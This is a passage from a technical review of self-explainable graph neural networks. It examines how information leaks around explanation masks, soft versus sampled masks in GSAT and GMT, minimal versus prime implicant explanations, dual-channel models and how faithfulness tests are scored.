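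### Four ways around the mask

The extractor passes messages over the whole graph before it scores anything. After one round in which each atom adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, C3 holds a 1 in propanol and a 0 in butane. If the classifier starts from these vectors, dropping the C3–O bond doesn't remove the information that an oxygen is attached, because C3's vector already contains it. Pooling layers that follow message passing have the same weakness.

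Suppose instead the classifier starts from the raw features, but the C3–O bond has a score of 0.2 rather than 0. In the classifier's first round, C3 receives 0.2 from the oxygen in propanol and 0 from the extra carbon in butane. The signal is weaker, but a weight of 5 in the next layer would restore it to 1.

If the oxygen has a score of exactly 0, it sends no messages, but the readout may still include it, as in L2xGNN. A readout that sums all four atoms still gives 1 for propanol and 0 for butane.

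Finally, some GNNs add a virtual node connected to every atom. This node combines all the atoms' vectors and sends the result back to them, so it can carry the oxygen's 1 to each carbon without using the C3–O bond.

In their 2025 paper on faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues set out four design choices that close these routes:

| Design choice | What it requires | What it stops in propanol |
|---|---|---|
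| Content features (CF) | The classifier reads the raw input features, not the extractor's vectors | C3 arriving with the oxygen's data already in it |
| Hard scores (HS) | Everything outside the mask has a score of exactly zero | The message of 0.2 from the oxygen to C3 |
| Explanation readout (ER) | The final readout combines only the nodes in the explanation | The oxygen's 1 in the final sum |
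| Local aggregation (LA) | Nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours | The virtual node's detour |

In practice, their explanation readout multiplies each node's vector by the average score of its edges. The oxygen has only one bond, so its vector is multiplied by 0 if that bond scores 0, but by 0.2 if it scores 0.2. With soft scores, this readout therefore reduces how much information from outside the mask reaches the prediction but doesn't block it completely.

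### Which models meet the conditions

Azzolin and colleagues checked five models. GISST, GSAT and RAGE are self-explainable GNNs. CIGA and LECI are designed to find a subgraph whose link to the label stays stable, to help them remain accurate when the data changes. "Varies" means both versions exist and developers choose between them by validation.

| Model | Hard scores | Explanation readout | Content features | Local aggregation |
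|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | no | no | yes | yes |
| GSAT | no | no | yes | varies |
| RAGE | no | no | yes | yes |
| CIGA | top-k selection | yes | varies | varies |
| LECI | no | no | yes | varies |

The "yes" for CIGA's readout is doubtful because the same paper later modifies CIGA by adding an explanation readout, and CIGA's results change.

To see whether the missing choices matter, Azzolin and colleagues added them and measured accuracy and faithfulness again. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 100 and is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so a low value of either lowers the score. They tested sufficiency by replacing the complement with another graph's or deleting random edges from it, and necessity by deleting random edges from the explanation.

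The table shows some of the largest effects. Motif2 and Motif-Size are synthetic datasets in which an attached shape determines the label. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. CMNIST contains coloured digits, with new colours in the test data. The CIGA and LECI rows show results on test data that differs from the training data.

| Model and dataset | Added | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness |
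|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, Motif2 | hard scores | 92 → 53 | 61 → 24 |
| GSAT, Motif-Size | hard scores | 90 → 54 | 60 → 22 |
| RAGE, BBBP | hard scores | 82 → 84 | 33 → 46 |
| GSAT, Motif-Size | explanation readout | 90 → 90 | 60 → 65 |
| CIGA, Motif2 | explanation readout | 46 → 45 | 38 → 54 |
| CIGA, Motif2 | content features | 46 → 53 | 38 → 49 |
| CIGA, CMNIST | content features | 23 → 13 | 36 → 49 |
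| LECI, CMNIST | local aggregation | 26 → 46 | 48 → 57 |
| LECI, CMNIST | all three missing choices | 26 → 75 | 48 → 61 |

The explanation readout was the change that most reliably raised faithfulness. It did so in 10 of 15 cases and lowered it in one, though several of the gains were only one or two points. These counts exclude two datasets, one of molecules and one of sentences, where no small explanation seemed to help. Most of the changes lowered faithfulness on those two datasets. GSAT and LECI gave almost every edge in them the same score, so the classifier had no small subgraph to rely on.

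Hard scores had the most uneven effect. They raised RAGE's faithfulness and accuracy on all four datasets but badly hurt GSAT's results on Motif2 and Motif-Size. GSAT's accuracy on its training data also fell to about 50%, which suggests that training failed. To train the extractor, Azzolin and colleagues used the hard mask to make predictions and the soft one to compute the training signal. The changes that would improve the mask can differ between the two.

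A second experiment, with different training settings, supports this reading. GSAT with hard scores reached 86% accuracy on Motif2 graphs with unfamiliar bases, compared with 75% for the soft version. GSAT can therefore classify these graphs without soft scores, but its faithfulness still fell from 58 to 42.

Closing a leak may not raise the score, because the test reruns the whole model on each altered graph. Suppose a strict mask passes only propanol's carbon chain to the classifier. When we replace the oxygen with a carbon, the extractor runs on the new molecule and may select a different part of the chain. The prediction can then change even though no information bypassed the mask. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that preventing leaks is not enough, and that the extractor must also be stable when irrelevant parts of the graph change.

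### A soft mask is not an average of hard ones

Soft scores cause a further problem when we read them as probabilities, so that a score of 0.5 on a bond means the bond belongs to the explanation half the time. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) showed that the model's output generally differs from its average output over subgraphs drawn with these probabilities.

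They write the average as

$$F(\alpha; G) = \sum_{S \subseteq G} f(S) \prod_{e \in S} \alpha_e \prod_{e \notin S} (1 - \alpha_e)$$

Here $S$ is a possible subgraph, $f(S)$ is the classifier's output for it, and the two products give the probability of drawing $S$ when each edge $e$ has score $\alpha_e$. $F$ is called the subgraph multilinear extension. Propanol has three bonds and therefore eight subgraphs, but a molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion. Models such as GSAT avoid running the classifier on every subgraph by running it once on the soft graph, with each edge weighted by its score.

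The shortcut fails even in a linear network with two rounds of message passing, because a signal can travel from the oxygen to C3 and back, crossing the same bond twice. If the bond has a score of 0.5, the soft mask halves the signal at each crossing, which leaves 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the hard subgraphs, the bond is present for both crossings or for neither, so the true average is 0.5.

For the whole molecule, every atom's feature is 1, all three bonds have a score of 0.5, and the readout sums the atoms. Without self-connections or trained weights, the output is the number of two-step walks, counting each direction separately.

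| Bonds kept | Number of subgraphs | Two-step walks in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| Two that share an atom | 2 | 6 |
| Two that share no atom | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 10 |

All eight subgraphs are equally likely, so the average is 32/8 = 4. The soft mask multiplies each of the ten walks in the full molecule by 0.25, which gives 2.5. A classifier that predicted "soluble" above 3 would predict "insoluble" from the soft mask, even though the average output is above 3.

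The mismatch disappears only if the output is linear in the mask. Chen and colleagues prove that this is impossible for a linear GNN with more than one masked round, and they report larger errors for more complicated networks.

Averaging over the sampled subgraphs also limits leakage in a way that a soft mask does not. Suppose the C3–O bond has a score of 0.2, and information about the oxygen can reach the classifier only through that bond. The bond is missing from four fifths of the sampled subgraphs, and in those the classifier cannot distinguish propanol from butane. If the extractor leaves the scores unchanged, replacing the oxygen can change the average probability of a label by at most 0.2. With a soft mask, a later layer can amplify the weak message, so the change could be much larger, and a low score is not a reliable sign of low influence.

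### How much GSAT's predictions depend on its mask

Chen and colleagues introduced counterfactual fidelity to measure how closely a model's predictions follow its mask. Formally, if the true label probabilities of two graphs differ by at least $\delta$, the model's predictions for them must differ by at least $\epsilon\delta$. A larger $\epsilon$ means a more responsive model.

Since nobody can check every pair of graphs, the researchers used a simpler test. They replaced a model's mask with random ones whose pre-sigmoid scores had the same mean and spread as the original's. They averaged the total variation distance between the old and new predictions. With two labels, this distance is the change in one label's probability, so a move from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as 0.3.

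On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's predictions were two to three times less sensitive to scrambling the mask than those of a version that averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. Scrambling should matter a good deal if the mask determines what the classifier receives, so the low sensitivity suggests that information from outside the mask may still reach the prediction.

A prediction that stays the same when the mask changes doesn't show that information leaked, because the mask may contain many redundant edges. High sensitivity doesn't show that a mask contains the real reasons either. If an extractor used green and violet nodes as a code for the label, random scores would scramble the code and change many predictions. Counterfactual fidelity measures how much the classifier uses the mask, not why the extractor chose it.

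### GMT, the proposed repair

To bring the output closer to the average, Chen and colleagues designed the Graph Multilinear neT, or GMT, which has two versions.

The linear version, GMT-lin, applies the mask in only one round of message passing. On the trip from the oxygen to C3 and back, the signal is now multiplied by the score of 0.5 only once, which gives the correct 0.5. But the other rounds use every edge at full strength, so the oxygen can still send its message to C3 even if the C3–O bond has a score of 0. GMT-lin thus makes the output more nearly linear in the mask by letting more information from the graph bypass it.

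The sampled version, GMT-sam, draws several hard subgraphs, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that this average approaches the true one as the number of samples grows. With two labels and 200 samples, their bound implies an error of at most 0.2 with at least 86% probability. In their experiments, interpretation improved with more samples and then levelled off, and too many samples could make training harder.

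Drawing many samples is slow, so the method then freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier that needs only one. The guarantee applies to the average over many samples, not to this final classifier.

The table compares how well the masks ranked the known important edges, using GIN in every model.

| Dataset | GSAT (AUC, %) | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 98.9 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
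| Mutag | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| MNIST-75sp | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 85.5 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 84.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 65.3 | 80.6 | 73.5 |

GMT-sam made substantial gains of 11 to 12 points on the first two versions of Spurious-Motif. Its gain in the last row is less certain, because another table in the same paper lists GSAT at 73.0 there, which would leave GMT-sam ahead by less than a point. GMT-lin also did well on data with positions in space, reaching 96.2% on SynMol, a set of molecules, compared with 93.9% for GMT-sam and 89.2% for LRI, a model related to GSAT.

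GMT-sam also made better predictions on Spurious-Motif, but most of that improvement came from the new classifier:

| Model | b = 0.5 (accuracy, %) | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, original classifier | 47.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
| GSAT, new classifier | 46.5 | 45.1 | 47.8 |
| GMT-sam, original classifier | 46.9 | 48.8 | 46.8 |
| GMT-sam, new classifier | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

Retraining barely helped GSAT, so the additional training alone does not explain the gain. GMT-sam's extractor seems to have produced masks from which a new classifier could learn more. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the extractor had removed misleading parts of the graph, and the AUC figures support that reading. Accuracy after retraining would not be enough evidence on its own, because a new classifier could also learn a code hidden in the masks.

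Azzolin and colleagues' 2026 theorem on degenerate explanations also covers GMT-lin, because making the output linear in the mask does not stop the extractor from using a code. The theorem does not cover GMT-sam.

### The right subgraph can still give an unstable prediction

Leaks also matter for models that must work on new kinds of data. Models such as CIGA and LECI rely on the assumption that each graph contains a stable part, which determines the label in every data source, and other parts that vary between sources. Their extractors are trained to find the stable part, which is meant to make the predictions stable too.

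In their 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues prove that even if the extractor selects exactly the stable subgraph, the prediction depends on the source of the data unless that subgraph is also strictly sufficient. A subgraph is strictly sufficient when no change to the rest of the graph can affect the output.

Suppose the –OH group alone determines solubility, and a model's mask correctly selects the C3–O bond in propanol, but the model's readout still includes every atom. The model adds 3 points for the –OH group, subtracts 0.2 for each carbon and predicts "soluble" if the total is positive. Propanol scores 2.4. An alcohol with twenty carbons scores −1, so the model wrongly predicts "insoluble" even though the mask still selects the correct bond. A developer who trained and tested the model only on small alcohols would not notice this error.

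The proof follows almost directly from the definition of strict sufficiency. If strict sufficiency fails, some change outside the stable subgraph must affect the output, and everything outside that subgraph can vary with the source. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the new data contains such changes. For example, if the only outside change that affects the output is the addition of a chain of a thousand carbons, the model could still be reliable for ordinary molecules.

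Azzolin and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's average probability for the correct label can move between familiar and unfamiliar data. In simplified form, it is

$$\big|\,\bar p_{\text{familiar}} - \bar p_{\text{unfamiliar}}\,\big| \;\le\; k_1 \lambda_{\text{structure}} + k_2 \lambda_{\text{features}} + \lambda_{\text{sufficiency}}$$

The first two terms measure how far the selected subgraph is from the stable one, in edges and in node features. The third measures how much the output changes when the complement does. Each term adds the values for the two kinds of data, and the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how sharply the model can respond to a change in its input. A perfect mask makes the first two terms zero but leaves the third. The bound is an upper limit on the difference, not an estimate of it, and because it concerns averages, opposite changes in individual predictions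 could cancel out.

The feature term covers information that leaks through message passing before masking. Of 13 models that Azzolin and colleagues reviewed, only LRI and LECI addressed the stability of node features.

They then compared CIGA, GSAT and LECI on three synthetic datasets. The more plausible and faithful a model's masks were, the less its predictions differed between familiar and unfamiliar graphs, with a correlation of −0.83. The correlation rests on nine points and combines plausibility with faithfulness, so it cannot show how much faithfulness contributes by itself. The two need to be measured separately, because CIGA's masks tended to match the stable subgraph better than GSAT's but were less sufficient.

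### Whether a strict mask is affordable

RAGE comes closest to a test of strict masking. It already takes raw features as input and uses only local aggregation, so adding hard scores and an explanation readout gives it all four design choices.

| Dataset | RAGE accuracy (%) | With all four choices | RAGE faithfulness | With all four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaMS | 96 | 96 | 33 | 46 |
| Motif2 | 83 | 83 | 64 | 64 |
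| Motif-Size | 74 | 75 | 63 | 62 |
| BBBP | 82 | 82 | 33 | 43 |

A strict mask did not reduce RAGE's accuracy, but it raised faithfulness on only two of the four datasets. GSAT with hard scores and an explanation readout lost 35 points of accuracy on Motif2, and GISST with the same additions lost 3 points on BBBP. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model and on how it learns a hard mask. It may also depend on the task. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) reports that ordinary self-explainable GNNs predicted less well on a molecular dataset, AIDSC1, when training strongly favoured small masks, while models with a second, interpretable channel still solved the task.

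RAGE's modest faithfulness scores may be partly due to how faithfulness was measured. Azzolin and colleagues turned masks into subgraphs by taking the top 30%, 60% or 90% of edges, and reported the best result. If a hard mask keeps only a fifth of the edges, even the 30% subgraph includes edges that the model dropped.

A cleaner experiment would test the classifier separately from the extractor. Researchers could compute a mask for propanol, freeze it, replace the oxygen with a carbon and run only the classifier. Any change in the output would be a leak. They could then rerun the extractor on the altered molecule, and any further change would come from the new mask. In a correctly built strict model, the output must stay the same with the frozen mask but could still change a lot with the new one. Azzolin and colleagues argue that a strict mask would be perfectly faithful if changes outside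 the mask never altered the extractor's selection and the classifier gave every distinct subgraph a distinct output. They describe this as a conceptual blueprint, partly because it is doubtful whether GNNs can learn such a classifier.

Researchers could measure how much accuracy strict masking loses by training soft and strict versions of the same model on synthetic graphs. They could also give the strict classifier the correct masks. If it predicted well with those masks but badly with its own, the problem would be in learning hard masks. If it predicted badly even with the correct masks, while the soft version did well, that would be evidence that the soft version's accuracy depended on information from outside those masks.

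## Whether a small subgraph that explains the prediction exists

Preventing leaks helps only if a small part of the graph accounts for the prediction. Most mask methods assume this. Azzolin and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on faithfulness, call it a tacit assumption of research on explanations.

The assumption that a small subgraph explains the prediction holds when the task is to detect an –OH group in a molecule. In propanol, the C3–O bond determines the answer, and a longer carbon chain wouldn't change that. The assumption fails when the task is to tell whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. In a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, recolouring any blue node red makes the totals equal and changes the answer, so all five blue nodes matter.

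### When the only perfect explanation is the whole graph

For some GNNs, a perfectly faithful explanation is never small, whatever the task. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for injective GNNs without an extractor. An injective network never gives two different inputs the same output. Designers often want this property because it lets a network distinguish as many graphs as message passing allows.

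The proof uses a strict definition of faithfulness. Changes outside the explanation must leave the exact output probabilities, not just the label, the same, and every change inside it must alter those probabilities.

Suppose an injective network gives propanol a 0.93 probability of being soluble, and an explanation leaves out C1. Removing C1 produces a different graph, so the probability must change, if only to 0.9299, and the explanation is not strictly sufficient. The same argument applies to every other atom and bond, so the explanation must include the whole molecule. The whole molecule meets the definition because nothing lies outside it and any change to it alters the output. If the network labels single nodes instead of graphs, the explanation is everything within $L$ steps of the node, where $L$ is the number of rounds of message passing.

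This explanation doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A network trained to predict solubility and one trained to predict toxicity would have the same perfectly faithful explanation for propanol, so a reader would learn nothing about either network from it.

The result depends on requiring perfect faithfulness. If we require only that the label stays "soluble", a fall from 0.93 to 0.9299 doesn't matter, and a smaller explanation may pass. Azzolin and colleagues accept that researchers can settle for less than perfect faithfulness. Their proof also covers only changes to what is already in the graph. If a tester can add nodes, a strictly faithful explanation may not exist. For the colour task, adding enough red nodes would overturn any explanation.

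The result need not apply to models with an extractor, because the extractor discards differences between graphs. If it selects the same –OH group from propanol and from a longer alcohol, the model gives both the same output, so the model as a whole is not injective, even if its classifier is. A small mask can then be perfectly faithful, provided that no information from outside the mask reaches the classifier and the selection is stable. The task must also allow it. If the task is to predict the majority colour, and an extractor keeps the same two blue nodes when other nodes change colour, the model's prediction will stay the same when the majority changes, and it will be wrong.

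### Minimal and prime implicant explanations

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* compares two kinds of small explanation. Let $f(R)$ be the label the model gives when the subgraph $R$ is its entire input. A minimal explanation of $f(G)$ is a subgraph $R$ of $G$ such that $f(R) = f(G)$ and no smaller subgraph gets the same label.

A prime implicant explanation must also keep the label when we put back any of the parts that it leaves out:

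$$f(R') = f(G) \quad \text{for every } R' \text{ with } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$$

In addition, no smaller part of $R$ may meet this condition. The name comes from logic. *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction* (Weinbauer, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that is true when $x$ and $y$ both hold or when $z$ does not. Its prime implicants are "$x$ and $y$" and "not $z$", because either one guarantees the result.

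In the graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, a single blue node is a minimal explanation for "more blue than red", since that subgraph has one blue node and no red ones. It is not a prime implicant explanation, because adding back the three red nodes reverses the label. Any four blue nodes form a prime implicant explanation, since they outnumber the red nodes no matter which other nodes are added back.

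The table compares four rules. The last column shows the smallest mask that is fully sufficient and whose removal, in whole or in part, can change the label. A bond includes the two atoms it joins.

| Rule | Graph | Minimal explanation | Prime implicant explanation | Smallest sufficient mask with some necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an oxygen | Propanol | the oxygen | the oxygen | the oxygen |
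| Has at least one bond | Propanol | any one bond | any one bond | all three bonds |
| Every atom has a bond | Propanol | any one bond | C1–C2 and C3–O | C1–C2 and C3–O |
| More blue than red | Five blue, three red | any blue node | any four blue nodes | any four blue nodes |

The second and third rules have the same minimal explanations in every graph where they give the same label, so a reader who sees only these explanations cannot tell the rules apart, no matter how many graphs they come from. The rules' prime implicant explanations do differ. The rules "more blue than red" and "contains a blue node" also share a minimal explanation, a single blue node.

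Minimal explanations can also be odd when a rule fails. The rule "every atom has a bond" is false if two atoms share a bond and a third has none, and a chemist would give the third atom as the reason. But each of the three atoms has no bond when taken alone, so each is an equally good minimal explanation.

### What the training losses favour

These weaknesses matter because the losses of GISST, GSAT, LRI and GMT favour minimal explanations. The paper proves this for a hard extractor and a model that is always right. It also assumes that the classifier applies the true rule to any graph it receives, including fragments, which rules out codes such as the green and violet nodes. The classification loss is then as low as it can be, and only the penalty on the mask remains. For a mask of $|R|$ edges in a graph of $|E|$ edges, with a penalty strength of $\lambda$, it is

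$$\lambda\,\frac{|R|}{|E|} \ \text{ for GISST}, \qquad \lambda\,|R|\ln(1/r) \ \text{ for the others}$$

Both are lowest for the smallest subgraph that keeps the label, so the best mask on the colour task is one node of the majority colour if the penalty is on nodes instead of edges. Like the green and violet nodes, this node doesn't show the comparison of the two totals.

The two kinds of explanation are the same when the rule is that a graph contains a certain motif, a small pattern of nodes and edges. Once a subgraph contains the motif, adding back the rest of the graph can't remove it. For these tasks, the losses favour masks that are provably sufficient.

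This guarantee covers only graphs that contain the motif. If a molecule is insoluble because it has no –OH group, no selection of its atoms can show that reason. The guarantee also does not ensure that a mask is necessary for the prediction. A mask has some necessity only if it overlaps every prime implicant explanation in the graph. For the rule "has at least one bond", a mask on one of propanol's bonds has zero necessity, and therefore a faithfulness score of zero, because the other two bonds still support the prediction.

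Larger graphs can need much larger explanations. For "every atom has a bond", a chain of 100 atoms needs at least 50 bonds. For the colour task, a graph with 50 blue nodes and 48 red ones needs 49 blue nodes. For "has at least one bond", the mask with the best faithfulness score is the whole graph. Such explanations are also hard to find, because even checking whether part of an input is sufficient for a neural network's prediction is NP-complete (*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, 2025). No known method can do this check quickly in every case.

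### Adding a readable rule

Instead of searching for large subgraphs, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proposes giving the model a second way to explain itself. A Dual-Channel GNN trains a self-explainable GNN alongside a simple rule. In the experiments, the rule adds up the features $x_u$ of all the nodes and applies a linear model with weights $W$:

$$\text{rule channel} = \text{sigmoid}\Big(W \sum_{u} x_u\Big)$$

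For coloured nodes, the sum is the number of nodes of each colour. A small network combines the two channels and learns how much weight to give each. Training gradually pushes each channel's output towards 0 or 1, so that the combining network can't extract extra information from intermediate values.

Three synthetic tasks tested whether the model would choose the right channel. The table shows the results with GSAT as the subgraph channel.

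| Task | GSAT alone (accuracy, %) | Both channels | Subgraph channel off | Rule channel off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there at least as many red nodes as blue? | 99 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Is there a cycle, and at least two red nodes? | 99 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Which of three shapes is present? | 93 | 93 | 34 | 93 |

The model used the rule for the first task, both channels for the second and the subgraph for the third. Switching off a channel it needed reduced accuracy to about chance. On the first task, the weights for red and blue were equal and opposite, which gives the correct rule, "red ≥ blue". On the second, with SMGNN as the subgraph channel, the rule required more than 1.23 red nodes on average, which means at least two.

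GSAT alone was almost as accurate on the first task, but its mask was useless as an explanation because most edges had scores close to 0.3, the value the penalty pulls them towards.

The rule channel often helped on unfamiliar graphs. On the second task, it raised SMGNN's accuracy on larger graphs from 55% to 93%. But on one unfamiliar version of the shapes task, where the rule can't help, accuracy fell from 62% to 43% for SMGNN and from 57% to 49% for GSAT.

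AIDS is a set of molecules labelled by activity against HIV, and AIDSC1 is a version that gives every atom an extra feature with the value 1, which makes atoms easy to count. When the researchers strongly penalised complicated models, the self-explainable GNNs alone had F1 scores of 68% to 70% on AIDSC1, while the Dual-Channel versions reached 99%. In most runs, the Dual-Channel models relied mainly on a rule, which was mostly a limit of about 13 or 14 atoms. The averages leave out the one or two runs in ten that didn't rely mainly on the rule. A mask on a few atoms could not have shown that the size of the molecule was enough to predict the label.

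The second channel can also make the mask more faithful, because the mask then has less to explain. One test divides the faithfulness of randomly shuffled masks by that of the real ones, so lower is better. On the task with cycles and red nodes, adding the channel lowered SMGNN's ratio from 0.65 to 0.04. On the shapes task, the ratio was 1.00 with or without the channel, so the real masks were no more faithful than shuffled ones, even though each graph contained a small shape that determined the label.

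A linear rule can count coloured nodes, but it can't express "every atom has a bond", which depends on how the atoms connect. A model would need a different kind of readable rule for that task.

### Tasks that do depend on a motif

Defenders of masks can reply that colour counting is an artificial task and that many scientific questions do depend on a local motif. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* itself makes the second point, citing work on structural alerts (groups of atoms associated with toxicity) and on the discovery of a structural class of antibiotics. It recommends subgraph explanations for tasks that depend on a local motif.

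Its experiments on real data give the defenders some support. On Mutag and the digits, the Dual-Channel models relied on the subgraph channel, and on BBBP they did so in nearly every run. On AIDS and a dataset of sentences, they mostly used the rule. A model's reliance on the subgraph channel shows that feature totals weren't enough, but the subgraph it needed could still have been large.

Weinbauer and colleagues studied GNNs that predict whether a chemical reaction is feasible. The bonds that change during a reaction form its centre, which is a natural motif, but the surrounding atoms also matter because two reactions can have identical centres when only one of them is feasible. The researchers computed prime implicant explanations for a GNN and had experts rate 179 of them. The explanations consistently contained the true chemical reason, but often included atoms and bonds that chemistry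 did not require, so a small chemical reason did not guarantee an equally small explanation of the model. The GNN may have relied on those extra parts, or it may have responded strangely to the incomplete reactions that the method uses as tests.

### Testing a particular dataset

A quick first test is to fit a linear model to feature totals and the number of nodes. If it matches the GNN, as it does on the AIDS dataset, the label can be predicted without any motif. Another warning sign is a mask that doesn't improve predictions. GSAT gave almost every edge the same score on LBAPcore (molecules) and SST2 (sentences). It reached 70% and 79% on them, while an ordinary GNN reached 69.7% and 79.7%.

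Measuring how prime implicant explanations grow with the graph would give stronger evidence. If they stay at about five atoms while the molecules grow from 10 to 30, there is a small subgraph for a mask to highlight, but not if they grow in proportion. For small graphs, researchers can use the search that Weinbauer and colleagues designed. It starts with the whole reaction and removes parts step by step. When a removal changes the label, the search rules out the remaining fragment and every smaller fragment inside it. The smallest fragments not ruled out are the prime implicant explanations.

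For linear models, the calculation is much faster. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, use a GNN that has no nonlinear steps between its rounds of message passing. Each feature $i$ of each nearby node adds a fixed amount $\delta_i$ to the predicted label's lead over a rival. If an explanation keeps the features in $S$, the smallest lead that removing other features could leave is

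$$\text{lead}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, \delta_i)$$

A small explanation exists when a few contributions dominate. If the contributions are 5, 1, 1 and −3, keeping only the first leaves a lead of at least 2, so one feature is enough. If five blue nodes contribute 1 each and three red ones −1 each, keeping three blue nodes could leave a tie, so we need four. To use this method on an ordinary GNN, researchers would first have to train a linear model to imitate the GNN, and the explanations would be only as good as the imitation.

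These measurements describe a trained model, and two accurate models may use different rules. On the AIDS dataset, separate runs of Dual-Channel GISST relied on different channels without losing accuracy. To find out whether the label itself depends on a motif, researchers would need test molecules for which the rules predict different labels, such as large molecules that contain the motif and small ones that lack it.

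## Whether faithfulness tests can catch a misleading mask

People who receive a mask usually can't inspect the computation behind it, but they can change the graph, rerun the model and check whether the prediction responds as the mask implies. Faithfulness tests score how well the response matches the mask, and they differ mainly in what they change.

### What each test changes

Call the highlighted part of the graph $R$ and its complement $C$, and let $p(y \mid G)$ be the probability that the model gives to label $y$ for graph $G$. The two fidelity scores compare the probability of the predicted label $\hat y$ before and after a deletion:

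$$\text{Fid}^- = |p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid R)|, \qquad \text{Fid}^+ = |p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid C)|$$

Fid− is the drop in the predicted probability when everything outside the mask is deleted, so it is low for a mask that is sufficient for the prediction. Fid+ is the drop when the part inside the mask is deleted, so it is high for a mask that is necessary. Suppose a model gives a 0.93 probability of "soluble" to propanol, 0.90 to the oxygen alone and 0.20 to the three carbons alone. A mask on the oxygen then has a Fid− of 0.03 and a Fid+ of 0.73, which are both good scores.

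The robust versions, RFid− and RFid+, delete random edges from the complement or from the highlighted part and average the change over many draws. Unfaithfulness, or Unf, makes the same deletion as Fid− but compares the probabilities of all the labels:

$$\text{Unf} = 1 - \exp\big(-\text{KL}(p(\cdot \mid G)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid R))\big), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

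The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. In the propanol example, Unf is about 0.006, but it would be 0.36 if the oxygen alone had a probability of 0.5.

In their 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues showed that these tests all fit one template, which gives two more general scores:

$$\text{Suf} = \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}[d(G, G')]\big), \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}[d(G, G')]\big)$$

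$G'$ is an altered graph, and $d$ measures how much the model's probabilities change. For Suf the alteration leaves $R$ unchanged, and for Nec it leaves $C$ unchanged. Higher scores are better for both.

| Test | Property | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fid−, Unf | sufficiency | deletes the whole complement |
| RFid− | sufficiency | deletes random edges of the complement |
| Suf | sufficiency | swaps in another graph's complement, deletes random edges of the complement, or both |
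| Fid+ | necessity | deletes the whole highlighted part |
| RFid+ | necessity | deletes each highlighted edge with a fixed probability |
| Nec | necessity | deletes a fixed number of highlighted edges |

### Masks against random subgraphs

Even a seemingly good Fid−, such as 0.14, means little until we know what an arbitrary subgraph would score. Christiansen and colleagues provided that baseline in 2023 by testing equal-sized random subgraphs. For GISST, the only model in their study that masks its input, the table gives the model's score first and the random subgraph's second. Their versions of Fid− and Fid+ record only whether a deletion turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, or the reverse.

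| Dataset | Unf (lower is better) | Fid− (lower is better) | Fid+ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| Mutag | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| BaMS | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.39 |

On BA-2Motifs, GISST's masks were clearly more sufficient than random subgraphs. On BBBP, they did worse than random subgraphs on all three measures, but GISST's Unf there had a standard deviation of 0.15 over five runs, so a single bad run could account for the gap. For another model, ProtGNN, the masks and the random subgraphs both had a perfect Unf of 0.00 on Mutag.

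Christiansen and colleagues' results suggest that the models are better at producing sufficient explanations than necessary ones, although they write the opposite. By their definitions, a low Fid− means that an explanation is sufficient. The best Unf and Fid− scores were 0.00 and 0.07, close to the ideal of 0, while the best Fid+ was 0.58, far from the ideal of 1. They also report that GISST's Unf on BaMS was 45% worse than random, but that figure fits the BBBP row.

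Even the corrected comparison is weak, because Fid+ has a practical ceiling on these tasks. If a model classifies two equally common shapes almost perfectly and a deletion reduces it to guessing, Fid+ is about 0.5. On BA-2Motifs, both GISST's masks and the random subgraphs reached that level. Deleting almost any part of the graph seems to have reduced the model to guessing, so a good mask could not score meaningfully higher than an arbitrary one.

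### Scores that depend on the choice of test

In principle, two versions of Suf can disagree about the same explanation by as much as the scale allows. Azzolin and colleagues prove this in the 2025 paper and conclude that a bank, for example, should not certify its explanations as faithful without saying how it altered the inputs. They also ranked three models on Motif2 by Suf, once with both swaps and deletions, and once with deletions only:

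| Test graphs | Swaps and deletions | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | LECI 81, GSAT 78, CIGA 65 | GSAT 84, LECI 82, CIGA 73 |
| Different from training | CIGA 85, LECI 83, GSAT 76 | LECI 88, CIGA 86, GSAT 79 |

The top model changes in both rows. But the top models are only two or three points apart, and some scores vary by more than that between runs, so this is better evidence against trusting narrow leads than against ranking models at all.

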